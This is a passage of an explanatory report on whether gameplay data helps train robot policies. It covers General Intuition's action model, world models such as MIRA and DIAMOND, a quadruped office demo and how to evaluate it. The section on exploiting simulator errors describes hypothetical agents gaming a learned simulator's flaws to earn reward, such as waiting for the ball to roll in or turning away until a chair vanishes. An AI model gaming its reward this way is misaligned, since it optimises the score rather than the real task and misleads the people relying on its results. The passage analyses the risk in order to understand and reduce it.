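
Most errors in a game are harmless, however, because players can correct them. The calculation is alarming only if the policy can't recover. A policy with this error rate makes an average of one mistake in 100 steps. It spends an average of one of those steps off course if it corrects each mistake by the next step, but about 37 if it never recovers from the first. It therefore matters how often the training data shows people recovering from mistakes.

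Game recordings may be quite good for teaching a model to recover from mistakes. Players bump into walls, miss jumps and take wrong turns all the time, so a large collection of clips will contain many recoveries. Predicting actions in chunks also helps a little, and Magne and colleagues found that chunks of 16 made NitroGen's movements more consistent. Developers can also let the policy act and have people correct it, which adds examples from the places where it goes wrong. General Intuition runs a jobs platform called Nerve, where players earn money for providing data and, according to GamesBeat, feedback on the models.

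The company has some evidence that its policy doesn't get permanently stuck. i-SCOOP describes a demonstration in which an agent had been playing a game like Fortnite for 100 hours without a break. But such games consist of short matches, and each new match puts the player back in a familiar situation, while a robot stuck under a desk gets no such reset. i-SCOOP also gives no score for the agent, so it's unclear how well it played.

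### Copying a habit without its cause

A model can predict actions accurately by relying on the wrong cue. Suppose a racing game displays a small light whenever the player brakes. A model trained on recordings of the game can match the recorded braking by learning to brake when the light is on. But when the model drives on its own, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake.

A controller overlay creates the same problem in a more obvious form, because the corner of the picture shows the inputs the model is supposed to predict. Magne and colleagues therefore covered the controller in every training video. General Intuition would have to do something similar with Medal's overlays, though it has not described how it prepares its clips.

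Repetition is harder to remove. A player who runs down a corridor holds the same key for many frames. If the player changes action once a second and the software samples 20 steps a second, a model that always repeats the last action will be right 95% of the time. It will be wrong each time the player decides to do something new. Accuracy on recorded clips is therefore a poor measure of a model, and a useful test has to let the model play the game.

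Players also act on information that isn't in the frames, such as the sound of footsteps, conversations with teammates and the memory of where they saw an enemy two minutes ago. General Intuition's agents receive only frames, according to Latent Space. When a player suddenly turns around because of a sound, the training example shows the turn but not its cause. With enough data, the model will learn to turn around occasionally in similar places. That might look convincingly human in a game, but it would serve no purpose in a delivery robot.

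### Are highlights a fair sample?

People save clips when something remarkable happens, so Medal's archive isn't a random sample of play. Suppose 1,000 players jump from a roof onto a moving truck, and 50 of them land it. If 40 of those 50 save a clip, but only 10 of the players who miss do, then 80% of the clips show the jump succeeding, even though it fails 95% of the time. A model that copies these clips will learn that people on roofs jump onto trucks, but it can't learn from them how often the jump fails.

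In June 2026, GamesBeat asked de Witte whether the data was skewed because players upload only their victories. He called this a shallow criticism and said the company had access to all sorts of data, including the action data from games. He also argued that no comparable data exists, and that starting with a very large dataset and working forward is better than starting with a small one.

The second part of this reply doesn't answer the objection, because more clips chosen in the same way will have the same bias. The first part could, if the company trains on ordinary play as well as highlights, but de Witte didn't say how much ordinary play there is. The crashes he mentions show that the clips aren't all victories, but they create a different problem. Behaviour cloning copies whatever actions it's trained on, so a clip of a crash teaches a model to drive the way the player did just before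 crashing, unless engineers remove the clip or mark it as a failure.

Selection also has advantages. Highlights probably show better players than average, and they contain fewer of the idle stretches that Magne and colleagues had to delete. But some of the missing material matters for robots. Much of what a robot should do in an office is dull, such as waiting for someone to pass or crossing an empty room slowly, and few players would save clips of similar moments in a game.

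According to Latent Space's notes, General Intuition plans to move from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying actions and being scored on the results. The company would use a world model to turn clips into situations that an agent can replay, and failures would then serve as examples of what to avoid.

### What has the company disclosed about its model?

General Intuition has described the inputs and outputs of its action model but has said very little about how the model works internally. The company first trains very large policies, then trains small ones to reproduce their outputs, a process called distillation. The small policies run in real time, which suits a robot that may have to carry its own computer. Latent Space's notes also say that the company used the same method on simple arcade-style games, then realistic games, and then real-world video.

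De Witte told GamesBeat that the models need between a tenth and a hundredth as much data as the largest AI models, such as Claude or ChatGPT. He didn't say how he compared frames of video with words of text, so the ratio means little. He also said in June 2026 that the company was "still very much in the pre-training stage". The Robot Report wrote the same month that the next version of the model had not yet gone through pre-training, so that summer's demonstrations used an earlier version.

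In its interviews, the company has not given the number of parameters, the type of network, the number of past frames the model takes as input, or the hours of play and computing power used for training. It has described its starting point as imitation learning, the standard form of which is behaviour cloning, but it has not published the exact formula it uses. Latent Space's notes say that the agents play like humans and sometimes better, but include no score or list of games. More detail is available about MIRA and about DIAMOND, an earlier system by some of the company's researchers, but both are world models, so their designs don't show how the action model works.

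Nvidia's team released NitroGen's weights, dataset and tests, so other researchers can repeat its experiments or try the model on a new game. Nobody outside General Intuition can yet do the same with its action model. An outside test could start with the comparison used for NitroGen, measuring General Intuition's model against an identical one trained from scratch, on a game that was not in its training data.

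## What does a learned simulator add?

Behaviour cloning teaches a policy only what people did. Suppose every player in the recordings goes left around a table, although going right is shorter. The policy will learn to go left too, because no clip shows what happens on the right. To do better than the people it copies, it has to try things and learn which ones work.

Learning by trial and error takes a great deal of practice. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) points out that OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2, needed thousands of years of play. Developers can run many copies of a game at once, but a robot can't practise faster than real time, and some of its mistakes break things. A world model might get around this by predicting what the camera will show after each action, so that the policy can practise on the predictions.

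### How an agent practises inside a world model

Practice for the office robot would start from a real camera image. The policy chooses an action, such as turning left, and the world model predicts the next image. Another model predicts a reward, which might be 1 for reaching the door, −1 for hitting something and 0 otherwise. The policy then chooses its next action based on the predicted image, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps.

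The software adds up the rewards from each step onwards, counting later ones for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If γ is 0.99, reaching the door after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 at the start, and reaching it after 100 steps is worth about 0.37, so quick routes score better. A value network, V, estimates the total that the policy usually gets from a given position. Training then changes the policy to increase this sum:

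Σₜ (Gₜ − V(oₜ)) log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The bracket measures how much better or worse than usual the policy's own actions turned out. Without it, the formula would be the sum from behaviour cloning, which counts every recorded action equally. If V was 0.4 and the robot got 0.61, the first action has a weight of 0.21 and becomes more likely. If the robot crashed after 50 steps, the weight is about −1 and the action becomes less likely.

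The world model also needs training. In the standard cycle, the policy acts in the real environment, then the world model trains on all the recordings so far. The policy practises inside the updated model before returning to the real environment. The policy doesn't have to start untrained. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, an independent reproduction of a 2025 method, first trains an agent by behaviour cloning and then improves it inside the world model.

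### IRIS, DIAMOND and GAIA-2

General Intuition's staff includes researchers who worked on three earlier world models, GamesBeat reports. They built them at universities and other companies.

IRIS, from the University of Geneva, learned old Atari games. It turns each frame into a short list of codes from a fixed vocabulary, then predicts the next frame's codes much as a language model predicts words. The benchmark allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play, while Atari agents without this limit usually get 500 times as much. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for a human player:

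score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

IRIS averaged a normalised score of 1.046, but a few very high scores pulled up that average. It beat the human score in 10 of the 26 games, and its median was below 0.3. In Breakout, where random play earns 1.7 points and a person earns 30.5, IRIS earned 83.7, for a normalised score of 2.85. In Alien, its normalised score was 0.03.

A fixed vocabulary can lose small details, and in driving, a distant traffic light or pedestrian may be only a few pixels wide. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced DIAMOND, which generates the image itself by starting from noise and removing it in steps. It averaged 1.46 on the same benchmark and scored 132.5 points in Breakout. Generating this detail took more computing, about 2.9 days per run on one graphics card, whereas *World Models* (2026), a survey of the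 field, reports 4.3 hours for STORM, a code-based model that averaged 1.27. The DIAMOND team also used 87 hours of recordings to train a playable imitation of one map from the shooting game Counter-Strike.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to real roads. The model, from the self-driving company Wayve, generates matching video for several car cameras. Users can specify the car's movements, the other road users and the surroundings, so they can produce rare situations as well as common ones.

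### How MIRA works

MIRA came out on 6 July 2026, two days before the TechCrunch interview. It simulates two-on-two Rocket League matches and draws each player's view. Four people can drive the cars by keyboard while a neural network produces all the video, with no graphics or physics engine. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIRA* how they trained the model and where it fails.

The training data is 10,000 hours of matches in three arenas, with Nexto, a publicly available bot, driving every car. 120 virtual machines recorded the video and key presses over about 26 days. The researchers also logged the exact position and speed of the ball and cars, but they kept this information for testing the model and never gave it to the model.

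MIRA predicts a compressed version of the video, produced by a codec, a pair of networks that compress video and restore it. The codec starts with DINOv3, an image network that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of pictures. The researchers left DINOv3 unchanged and trained a small layer to shrink its output and a decoder to turn the result back into video. For one player, two video frames of 288 by 512 pixels contain 884,736 numbers. The codec reduces these to a 9 by 16 grid with 32 numbers per cell, or 4,608 in total, 192 times fewer.

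The main network predicts the next compressed frame for all four players together. If z stands for the compressed views and a for the keys that the four players press, it estimates

P(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

The network stacks the four views into one picture, which helps it keep the ball's position consistent across them. It generates each frame with flow matching, the method π0 uses to generate movements. During training, the researchers sometimes hid a player's key presses from the network, so it also learned to keep a car playing when nobody controls it.

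Small errors can add up, as they do in a cloned policy, because each new frame builds on earlier generated ones. MIRA's training reduces this buildup with diffusion forcing, which adds a different amount of noise to each frame of a clip, so the network learns to continue from imperfect frames like the ones it will later produce.

Flow matching normally takes many small steps, which would be too slow for live play. In few-step distillation, the network learns to make one large step that ends where two half-sized steps would. Repeating this training at different step sizes lets the network replace many steps with one or two. The startup Alakazam, which trained its own one-billion-parameter version from the published code and data, cut the number of steps from eight to two. According to Alakazam's *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD*, this raised the speed only from 14.5 to 19.4 frames a second, because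 turning the compressed frames back into video still took most of the time.

The live model has five billion parameters and runs at 20 frames a second on a single Nvidia B200, a data-centre graphics processor. It keeps only the last 20 compressed frames, or two seconds of play, and drops the oldest each time it adds a new one. This rolling context window keeps the computation per frame constant however long the match lasts. The model therefore has no record of anything that has been out of all four views for more than two seconds.

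### How well does MIRA imitate the game?

Hu and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time in smaller, single-player models with about a billion parameters. Their main measures compare the statistics of generated and real footage, and lower numbers are better. The image distance looks at single frames, while the video distance also covers motion. These are the results four seconds into the generated video:

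| Version | Image distance | Video distance |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 codec and diffusion forcing | 10.7 | 163 |
| Same, but with an image network trained from scratch | 22.5 | 375 |
| Same, but trained to continue only from perfect frames | 32.5 | 944 |
| No codec, predicting pixels directly (better of two attempts) | 81.0 | 961 |

The codec trained from scratch reconstructed real video more sharply by one standard measure, but the world model built on it was worse. Hu and colleagues think DINOv3 helps because it gives similar scenes similar codes, so a slightly wrong prediction still decodes to a sensible picture. Predicting pixels also worked poorly, though it worked well for DIAMOND in Atari games, which may be because those games are visually much simpler. Hu and colleagues consider the best form of prediction an open question.

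With diffusion forcing, the image distance stayed nearly flat for five minutes, the longest period measured, although the model had trained on four-second clips. Without it, the distance was about ten times higher. In live use, the researchers saw matches continue for hours without collapsing. This is good evidence of stability but weaker evidence of accuracy. A simulator could produce realistic football while sending every shot slightly the wrong way, and these statistics might hardly change.

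To check whether the video follows the controls, the researchers trained a separate network to detect pressed keys from footage. They divided its accuracy on generated video by its accuracy on real clips that had been through the codec, so a score of 1 means the keys are equally easy to detect in both. The baseline model scored 0.91, and the two pixel models scored 0.61 and 0.49. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human judgements of how well different models followed the controls. Scores were lower for keys that the bots seldom pressed. They also kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving, so a simulator can look finished well before it is good enough to practise in.

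The amount of training data had a similar effect. Beyond 100 hours, more data barely changed the image distance but made the video follow the controls better. Below about 50 hours, both got much worse. Hu and colleagues describe their range as 100 to 10,000 hours, but each run was too short to cover more than about 2,000 different hours, so the experiment doesn't show what the other 8,000 would add.

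They also compared five multiplayer models of different sizes. Quality improved steeply from 100 million to one billion parameters, but the models with 2.5 billion and five billion were about equally good. To test physics, they trained a simple readout to find the ball's position from the numbers inside each model. Its error fell from 21.3 metres for the smallest model to 14.5 metres for the largest, which is still large on a pitch about 102 metres long, though a more complex readout might do better. In a second test, they trained a readout on real matches and applied it to generated ones. They report that the readout's positions follow the true ones, but they show only an example and don't give an average error.

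The evidence that multiplayer models do substantially better than single-player models is less clear than the paper's introduction suggests. Each multiplayer training step processes four views, so a fixed training budget allows only a quarter as many steps. At the smaller of two budgets, a multiplayer model trained from scratch failed badly, and the single-player model produced the best images of one player's view. With twice the budget, the multiplayer model reached an image distance of 9.9 (lower is better). Using the first quarter of that budget for single-player training lowered the distance to 9.4, which beat training only on single-player or only on multiplayer data.

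The clearer advantage of four views is that the model keeps better track of objects. In single-player models, a car that left the screen for too long was often gone when the camera turned back, and cars sometimes merged into the ball. The multiplayer model largely avoided losing cars this way because another player could usually still see them, and the researchers never saw it merge a car into the ball.

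### What still goes wrong

The remaining errors mostly involve things the bots did very rarely or almost always. A resting ball is rare in the data, and if nobody touches the ball for a while, it tends to start rolling towards a goal. At kick-off, the bots nearly always boost towards the ball, and MIRA sometimes boosts a player's car even when the player holds back. In roughly forty minutes of human play, the researchers counted about 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded, together about one every 22 seconds.

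The kick-off error resembles that of the racing policy that learned to brake when a light came on. If the bots always boost at the same moment, the model can learn to predict the boost from the scene without relying on the key press. Recordings with random key presses would weaken the link between the scene and the boost. The researchers did collect about 2,500 hours of matches in which some cars acted randomly or not at all, but they didn't train on them.

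After a goal, MIRA's replay always shows a different sequence of actions from the one that led to the goal. Occasionally the ball in the replay never reaches the net, and the match then stalls, because a full replay lasts longer than the two-second window. The clock can also stick. In one example, it read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53 over five seconds.

MIRA handles some unfamiliar situations well, however. The game stays coherent when people play, although their key actions are slower and much more variable than those of the bots, which make about 390 a minute. The figures for people come from about 5,000 hours of Medal clips, which the researchers used only for this comparison. The cars also stay still when nobody drives them, although the training data has no scene with all four parked. When a player sits in the goal, which the bots never do, one view occasionally dissolves into noise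 and recovers within moments.

### Does MIRA tell us anything about robots?

MIRA predicts scenes but doesn't choose actions for a robot. It can keep an uncontrolled car playing by drawing the car's movement, but it doesn't output the key presses that would produce that movement. Hu and colleagues didn't train an agent inside MIRA, so they haven't tested whether practice there would improve a policy, even in Rocket League.

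MIRA also doesn't test de Witte's claim about the value of Medal's data, because bots played all the training matches. It does support the narrower claim that exact records of actions let a model learn their effects in a fast game with collisions. The researchers chose Rocket League partly because they could log those actions precisely and record on a large scale.

One game in three arenas is also much easier to predict than an office. Given all four players' key presses, the next moment of Rocket League is nearly certain. In an office, a robot's world model would receive the robot's commands but would have no such input for a person about to step out from behind a desk. The limits Alakazam lists for its version include a lack of transfer to anything else and continuations that are plausible but not physically exact. Hu and colleagues leave real environments to future work.

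Other researchers can at least check much of this, because the team released its training code and data. The public training set is smaller than the one in the technical report. Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, the dataset page, lists about 1.79 million four-second segments, or roughly 2,000 hours of matches.

### The case for learned simulators in robotics

Engineers would probably not have thought to simulate the badly cut cardboard that caused problems for Physical Intelligence's box-folding robot. A world model trained on recordings of that shipment could learn how the sheets behave without anyone programming the physics. The robot could then practise separating them thousands of times in the model without using up cardboard.

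A learned simulator could also let engineers rehearse dangerous situations, as Wayve does with rare events on the road, and compare policies before putting them on a robot. Some robots use a learned model's predictions while they work. WATTBA's *Robot-AI uit Seoul stelt zich eerst voor hoe het eruit gaat zien* describes a model from Seoul National University that first generates images of how a task should turn out and then chooses movements to match. The model succeeded in almost eight out of ten real-world tasks, only slightly more than well-known competitors.

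The savings depend on the task. One MIRA step takes about 70 milliseconds and produces 100 milliseconds of play, so a B200 in the demo's set-up generates about 1.4 hours of four-player practice per hour. For walking, where fast conventional simulators already work well, a learned simulator of this kind would be an expensive replacement. It would be more useful for simulating cloth, packaging and crowded rooms.

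Developers also have to supply the reward. An office has no built-in score like an Atari game's, so they would need another model to judge whether the robot reached the door safely. If that model scores a near miss as a success, training will reinforce the behaviour that led to it.

### Can an agent exploit the simulator's errors?

The main objection is that a policy learns whatever earns rewards in the simulator, including tricks that work only there. Micheli and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on an accurate world model, because the policy learns entirely inside it. Hu and colleagues write that an inaccurate simulator can directly harm the agent's performance.

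MIRA's errors suggest how this could happen. An agent that earned points for goals might learn to leave the ball alone and wait for it to roll in. If a robot trained in a simulated office, and the simulator had only a two-second memory, the robot might learn to turn away from a chair until the chair vanished and then drive through the empty space, which would make it hit the chair in the real office.

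Even random errors in a simulator can mislead an agent. Suppose a robot compares 100 routes that all really take 10 seconds, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one second. On average, the route that looks fastest will appear to take about 7.5 seconds. With only 10 routes, it would appear to take about 8.5. A longer search finds larger errors, so more practice in a fixed simulator can improve the predicted results without improving the real ones.

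The training cycle in IRIS and DIAMOND partly fixes this problem. The policy regularly returns to the real game, where tricks that work only in the world model fail, and the world model then trains on recordings of those failures. For a robot, each return to the real world takes time and may damage something, so developers would want to find the worst errors before the robot acts on them. Starting each practice run from a real image and keeping it short also leaves less time for errors to build up.

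Better memory would remove some of the tricks. Odyssey's *Agora-1* describes a multiplayer world model that keeps an explicit record of the world's state and draws each player's view from it. In principle, a chair would stay in that record when nobody was looking at it. But Odyssey trained the model on the internal state of the game GoldenEye. A real office has no such data, so a robot would have to estimate the state from its sensors.

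Physical Intelligence has real robots practice instead. Hausman and Springenberg consider this experience essential for reinforcement learning, according to Sequoia Capital. The robots can't exploit a simulator's errors, but each attempt takes as long as the task does. A learned simulator would be useful to the company even if it only reduced the number of real attempts.

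## What did the test on a four-legged robot show?

A large four-legged robot walked around an office, choosing its path using images from a single front camera. People walked through the room, and new objects appeared as the robot moved. According to Silicon Canals, the robot used no additional sensors, and its model had trained entirely on games before engineers fine-tuned it on eight minutes of real-world data. i-SCOOP adds that this data came from the street, not the office.

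Neither account mentions a destination, and i-SCOOP describes the robot's default mode as exploration. That makes the result hard to score, because a robot that is only exploring can fail only by getting stuck or hitting something. This one occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin.

A front camera makes that kind of mistake likely. If the hind legs are 70 centimetres behind the camera and the robot walks at half a metre a second, they reach a chair about 1.4 seconds after the camera passes it. The chair is then out of view, so the policy has to rely on earlier images to avoid it. Games provide little training for this, because a first-person character usually has no body trailing behind the camera and no penalty for brushing against furniture.

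While the robot walked, an agent on a nearby monitor played the Fortnite-like game. i-SCOOP writes that "the same brain powers both", which is a fair description of the base model. But fine-tuning adjusts a model to one body, so the robot and the game agent may well have been running different versions of it.

### Which part of the robot did the model control?

A typical four-legged robot has 12 motors, three in each leg, and it can fall over if they move at the wrong moment. Most users never control the motors directly, because the robot comes with software that keeps it upright and accepts simple commands. OpenMind's *Unitree Go2 Quadruped Configurations*, a guide to running AI software on a popular Chinese robot, explains how to operate the robot with an Xbox controller. The A button makes it stand up, B makes it sit down, the directional pad steers it, and the front triggers turn it left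 or right.

The work is usually divided into layers like these:

| Layer | Input | Output | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering policy | Camera images | A command such as "forward" or "turn left" | A few to ten times a second |
| Locomotion controller | The command, plus the positions and speeds of the joints | A target for each joint | Tens of times a second |
| Motor electronics | The joint targets | Electric current | Hundreds of times a second or more |

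The locomotion controller can itself be a neural network. Google Research's 2023 project *SayTap* trained one by reinforcement learning. The controller receives joint readings, a desired speed and a pattern that specifies which feet should touch the ground at each moment. A language model turns a person's request into the pattern, and the controller computes the leg movements.

An AI model can therefore take over control of a robot at several levels. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a real Unitree Go2, a robotic arm and several simulated bodies, and varied the level from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

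General Intuition's model almost certainly sent steering commands while the robot's own controller moved the legs. Neither i-SCOOP nor Silicon Canals specifies this, but three details suggest it. Latent Space describes the company's intended customers as makers of "controller-based robots". According to i-SCOOP, de Witte says the model suits any machine that people can operate with a gamepad or with a keyboard and mouse. And a policy that receives only camera images lacks the joint readings it would need to keep a walking robot balanced. "No additional sensors" must therefore refer to the steering policy's inputs, since the controller would still have needed to sense the robot's body.

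The model only had to decide where to go and when to turn, which makes the result more believable but also more modest. If the model had controlled the robot's joints, it would have had to learn to walk from eight minutes of data, because game recordings contain nothing about leg motors. Steering is much closer to what players do. When a player holds "forward", the game's software moves the character's legs, just as the robot's controller moves its legs in the office.

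Predicting steering commands also takes far fewer numbers than predicting joint targets. A steering command might consist of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed, so ten commands a second would take 30 numbers. Targets for 12 joints, updated 50 times a second, would take 600.

A viewer could easily credit the model with skills that belong to the controller, such as staying upright after a stumble. Dividing the work between the two has a commercial advantage, since a wheeled robot or a drone can accept similar commands. But it means the test provides very little evidence about robots with hands.

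### What can a model learn from eight minutes?

The company hasn't said how often its policy chose an action. At an assumed ten decisions a second, eight minutes gives

8 × 60 × 10 = 4,800 examples.

Most of these examples would be nearly identical to the ones before them. At half a metre a second, the robot moves five centimetres between decisions and covers 240 metres in total. If it walked straight ahead 80% of the time, only 960 examples would show a turn. If each turn lasted two seconds, those examples would cover 48 turns.

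That could be enough to learn how a particular robot responds. Suppose it turns at 60 degrees a second and takes 0.3 seconds to react to a command. After the policy tells it to stop, the robot will turn another 18 degrees. A policy trained on games, where the view responds almost at once, would keep overshooting until it learned to stop earlier. The delay, the robot's speed and the height of its camera are each a single quantity, and 48 turns provide plenty of evidence about them.

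Eight minutes on a street is much too little to learn what desks, chairs and glass doors look like, or that a walking person will soon have moved. If the robot responded sensibly to these things, most of that ability must have come from earlier training.

The robot's performance may not be due entirely to training on games. Silicon Canals says the model had trained only on games, but Latent Space's notes from December 2025 describe a progression from games to real-world video and then to robotics. If the version in the robot had also trained on real video, that may have contributed. The model may also have started from a ready-made image network, as MIRA's codec did with DINOv3. Such a network already produces useful descriptions of furniture and people, so 4,800 examples might be enough to train a small policy on top of it to turn away from obstacles.

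### Was the test zero-shot?

The test was zero-shot only with respect to the office. The model had trained on this robot's camera and movements, but it could not have memorised where people would walk or where someone would put down a box.

The test is more convincing because the engineers recorded on the street rather than in the office where they tested the robot. If they had driven the robot around that office for eight minutes, the model could have learned the route between the desks. A street and an office also differ in lighting, floor and free space, and such differences often make robot policies fail.

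It isn't clear how else the two settings differed. A street recording may well include pedestrians, in which case moving people were not new to the robot. Takahashi reports that De Witte made a broader claim in September, that the company's models could act in real time in environments they had never seen. The office walk is one example of this. A stronger test would use many buildings chosen by people outside the company.

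### Navigation models that didn't learn from games

Researchers had already trained general navigation models on recordings from real robots. In 2023, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley released ViNT, a model trained on about 100 hours of driving and walking by eight kinds of robot. That is about 750 times as long as General Intuition's eight minutes, but tiny compared with Medal's archive.

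ViNT takes recent camera images and a picture of the place the robot should reach, then estimates how many steps away that place is and predicts a short series of points to head for. The researchers scaled the distances between these points by each robot's top speed so that recordings from fast and slow robots would look alike. A separate controller on each robot follows the points. With this setup, ViNT steered a four-legged robot that was not in its training data.

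General Intuition therefore wasn't the first to get a four-legged robot moving with very little data from that robot, since ViNT needed none. The new part is that the earlier training came from recordings Medal's players make for fun, whereas ViNT's 100 hours of data required people to run real robots.

NoMaD, a successor from the same group, is closer to the office test because it can explore without a destination. The researchers hid the goal picture in half of the training examples, so one network learned both to head for a goal and to explore without one. They tested it on a small wheeled robot in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places. NoMaD succeeded in 98% of the exploration trials and averaged 0.2 collisions per trial, while an older method tested alongside it succeeded in 77% and averaged 1.7. When NoMaD had a goal picture, it succeeded in 90% of the trials.

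NoMaD and General Intuition's model ran on different robots in different places, so these figures can't show which is better. They do show that researchers were already scoring robots' exploration three years before the office test.

CityWalker, which researchers at New York University presented in 2025, is closer to General Intuition's method. It trained on more than 2,000 hours of online videos of people walking and driving through cities. The researchers used software to estimate the camera's movements from the videos, and used these estimates as action labels. They then fine-tuned the model on several hours of recordings from a four-legged robot. De Witte's argument implies that exact labels from games should work better than such estimates, but game pictures look less like real streets. A direct comparison would show which of these differences matters more.

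More recent robots have gone much further than one office. WATTBA's *Robothond wandelt met AI grotendeels zelfstandig door Zwitserse Alpen* (2026) reports that a robot dog completed a 10.1-kilometre mountain route near Zermatt, largely on its own. At half a metre a second, that distance would take more than five and a half hours. The navigation system, from researchers at ETH Zürich and Apple, let the robot choose where it could walk safely. How often it needed help matters, because a robot that needs help once in ten kilometres is much more useful than one that needs it every hundred metres.

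### How could the company show that games helped?

A video of a successful walk can't show how often the robot fails. If it completed ten walks without a collision, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 such walks, the upper limit would be about 3%. A useful report would give the number and length of the walks, the number of collisions, and how often a person took over. Takeovers are easy to leave out. On the Unitree Go2, for example, OpenMind notes that commands from the game controller override the AI's.

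"Occasionally" could also mean very different collision rates. A robot that hits something once an hour would have eight collisions in an eight-hour shift, while one that hits something once a minute would have 480.

Even an excellent success rate wouldn't show that the games were responsible. For that, the company would have to train other models on the same eight minutes and test them in the same rooms:

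| Training before the eight minutes | What a comparison with the full model would show |
|---|---|
| None | The total benefit of pre-training |
| A general image network, with no games | Whether games add anything to ordinary visual knowledge |
| The same game clips, without action labels | Whether recording the players' actions matters |
| Game clips with labels inferred from the video | Whether Medal's labels are better than estimated ones |

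The last two comparisons matter most for the company's value. If a model trained without Medal's action labels steered the robot equally well, competitors could copy much of the result using public gameplay videos.

The comparison would need a fair number of trials. Suppose the full model succeeded in 16 of 20 walks and a model without game training succeeded in 12 of 20. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from about −8 to +48, so game training might have made no difference or even lowered the success rate. With 200 walks per model and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 11 and 29 points.

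The company could also test the model after different amounts of robot data, such as zero, one, eight and 60 minutes. Its sales argument is that customers will need less data of their own. If a model without game training performed just as well after an hour of recording, game training would save a customer only that hour, which is hardly worth paying for. The saving would be substantial if the model without game training still performed worse after 100 hours.

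By early December 2026, General Intuition had not published the number of trials, a success rate or any of these comparisons for the office robot. The only figure from the test relevant to the company's main claim is the eight minutes of data that went into the model, which doesn't measure how well the robot performed.

### Later robot results

The company has also tested its model on drones and in driving games, according to i-SCOOP, which gives no results for either. A drone would be a useful second test after the four-legged robot because it moves up and down as well as across a room, and a collision can end the flight. In his August interview with Newcomer, De Witte discussed the transfer from games to robots and reasons why humanoid robots may not be the future. Neither that interview nor the September funding announcement came with a published measurement of a robot's performance.

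The first outside evidence may come from customers. According to i-SCOOP, the company prefers partners that have varied robots, useful real-world data and technical teams it can learn from. One planned use is testing robots in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy, of a factory floor. These partners could report how much recording the model saved them, but they would probably get better results than a typical buyer because the company chose them for their suitability.

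If General Intuition trains later versions of its model on recordings from its partners' robots, the role of games could also become harder to measure, because any improvement might come from those recordings. The company's jobs platform, Nerve, could have the same effect, since players who start by labelling data there can progress to operating robots remotely. The comparison with a model not trained on games would be easiest to run now, before much of this robot data is used in training.

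## Does training on games help robots in controlled experiments?

Several research groups have compared two versions of a robot policy, only one of which was trained on games. None used Medal's clips, and their gameplay datasets were far smaller. The game-trained policies usually did better, by up to about 20 percentage points overall, but it is often unclear how much of the improvement came from the games.

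### The argument for transfer

De Witte's plan depends on three premises:

1. Games and robots pose many of the same problems of seeing, moving and reacting.
2. A model can learn to solve these problems without tying the solution to one body.
3. A little data is then enough to adapt the model to a new body.

If all three hold for a particular job, a robot maker can replace most of its own recordings with gameplay.

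The first premise is plausible for moving around. A player and a robot both have to notice a gap between two objects, judge whether it is wide enough, and start turning before they reach it. *D2E* (Choi, Jung et al., 2025) gives further reasons to expect transfer. Games require long sequences of actions towards a goal, and a model trained on many different games can't rely on the quirks of one.

*From Virtual Games to Real-World Play* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second premise. The video generator it describes was trained with action labels only from the racing game Forza Horizon 5, yet commands such as "turn left" also steered bicycles and pedestrians in realistic generated video. The model had apparently learned what the command means separately from the car. But it controlled only generated video, where a bicycle doesn't have to keep its balance.

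Whether the third premise holds depends on how much of the robot's task the games have covered. For example, a robot that has learned from games to approach a cup would still have to learn to hold it.

### What do games leave out?

In many games, a player picks up a cup by standing near it and pressing a key. The game then attaches the cup to the character's hand or moves it into an inventory. The player doesn't decide where to place each finger or how hard to squeeze, and the cup never slips. Recordings of such moments contain none of the hand movements a robot would need, no matter how many are collected.

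A supporter of the plan could reply that the robot's own demonstrations can cover the moment of contact, while games cover what comes before and after, such as finding the cup and carrying it around a chair. That division is reasonable, but it makes game training least useful for contact, which critics such as Brooks consider the hardest part of the job.

Virtual training can prepare a robot to handle objects if the virtual world includes the robot. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from Luma AI that practised simple tasks in a simulator and used no data from real robots. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts at real-world tasks, which included passing an object from one arm to the other in mid-air. The policy controlled robot arms in the simulator, whereas a policy trained on a shooting game controls a keyboard and mouse.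 The objection therefore applies more to ordinary games than to virtual worlds in general.

### What does the LIBERO benchmark measure?

Much of the evidence on game training comes from LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm tasks on which many models score well until someone moves the objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created it to study how a robot adds new skills to old ones. The full set has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each, but most studies report results on four groups of ten:

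- **Spatial:** put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their position.
- **Object:** pick up a particular item, such as a carton of milk, and put it in a basket.
- **Goal:** do different things with the same objects, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove.
- **Long:** complete a longer task, such as turning on the stove and putting a pot on it.

A policy usually gets 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in total.

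LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks as the demonstrations, with slightly different starting positions, so it is easier than it looks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the policy reached for the place where it had been. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports the same pattern of failures in GR00T N1.7, a newer Nvidia model. A higher LIBERO score therefore shows that a policy has learned its demonstrations better, but not that it can do something new.

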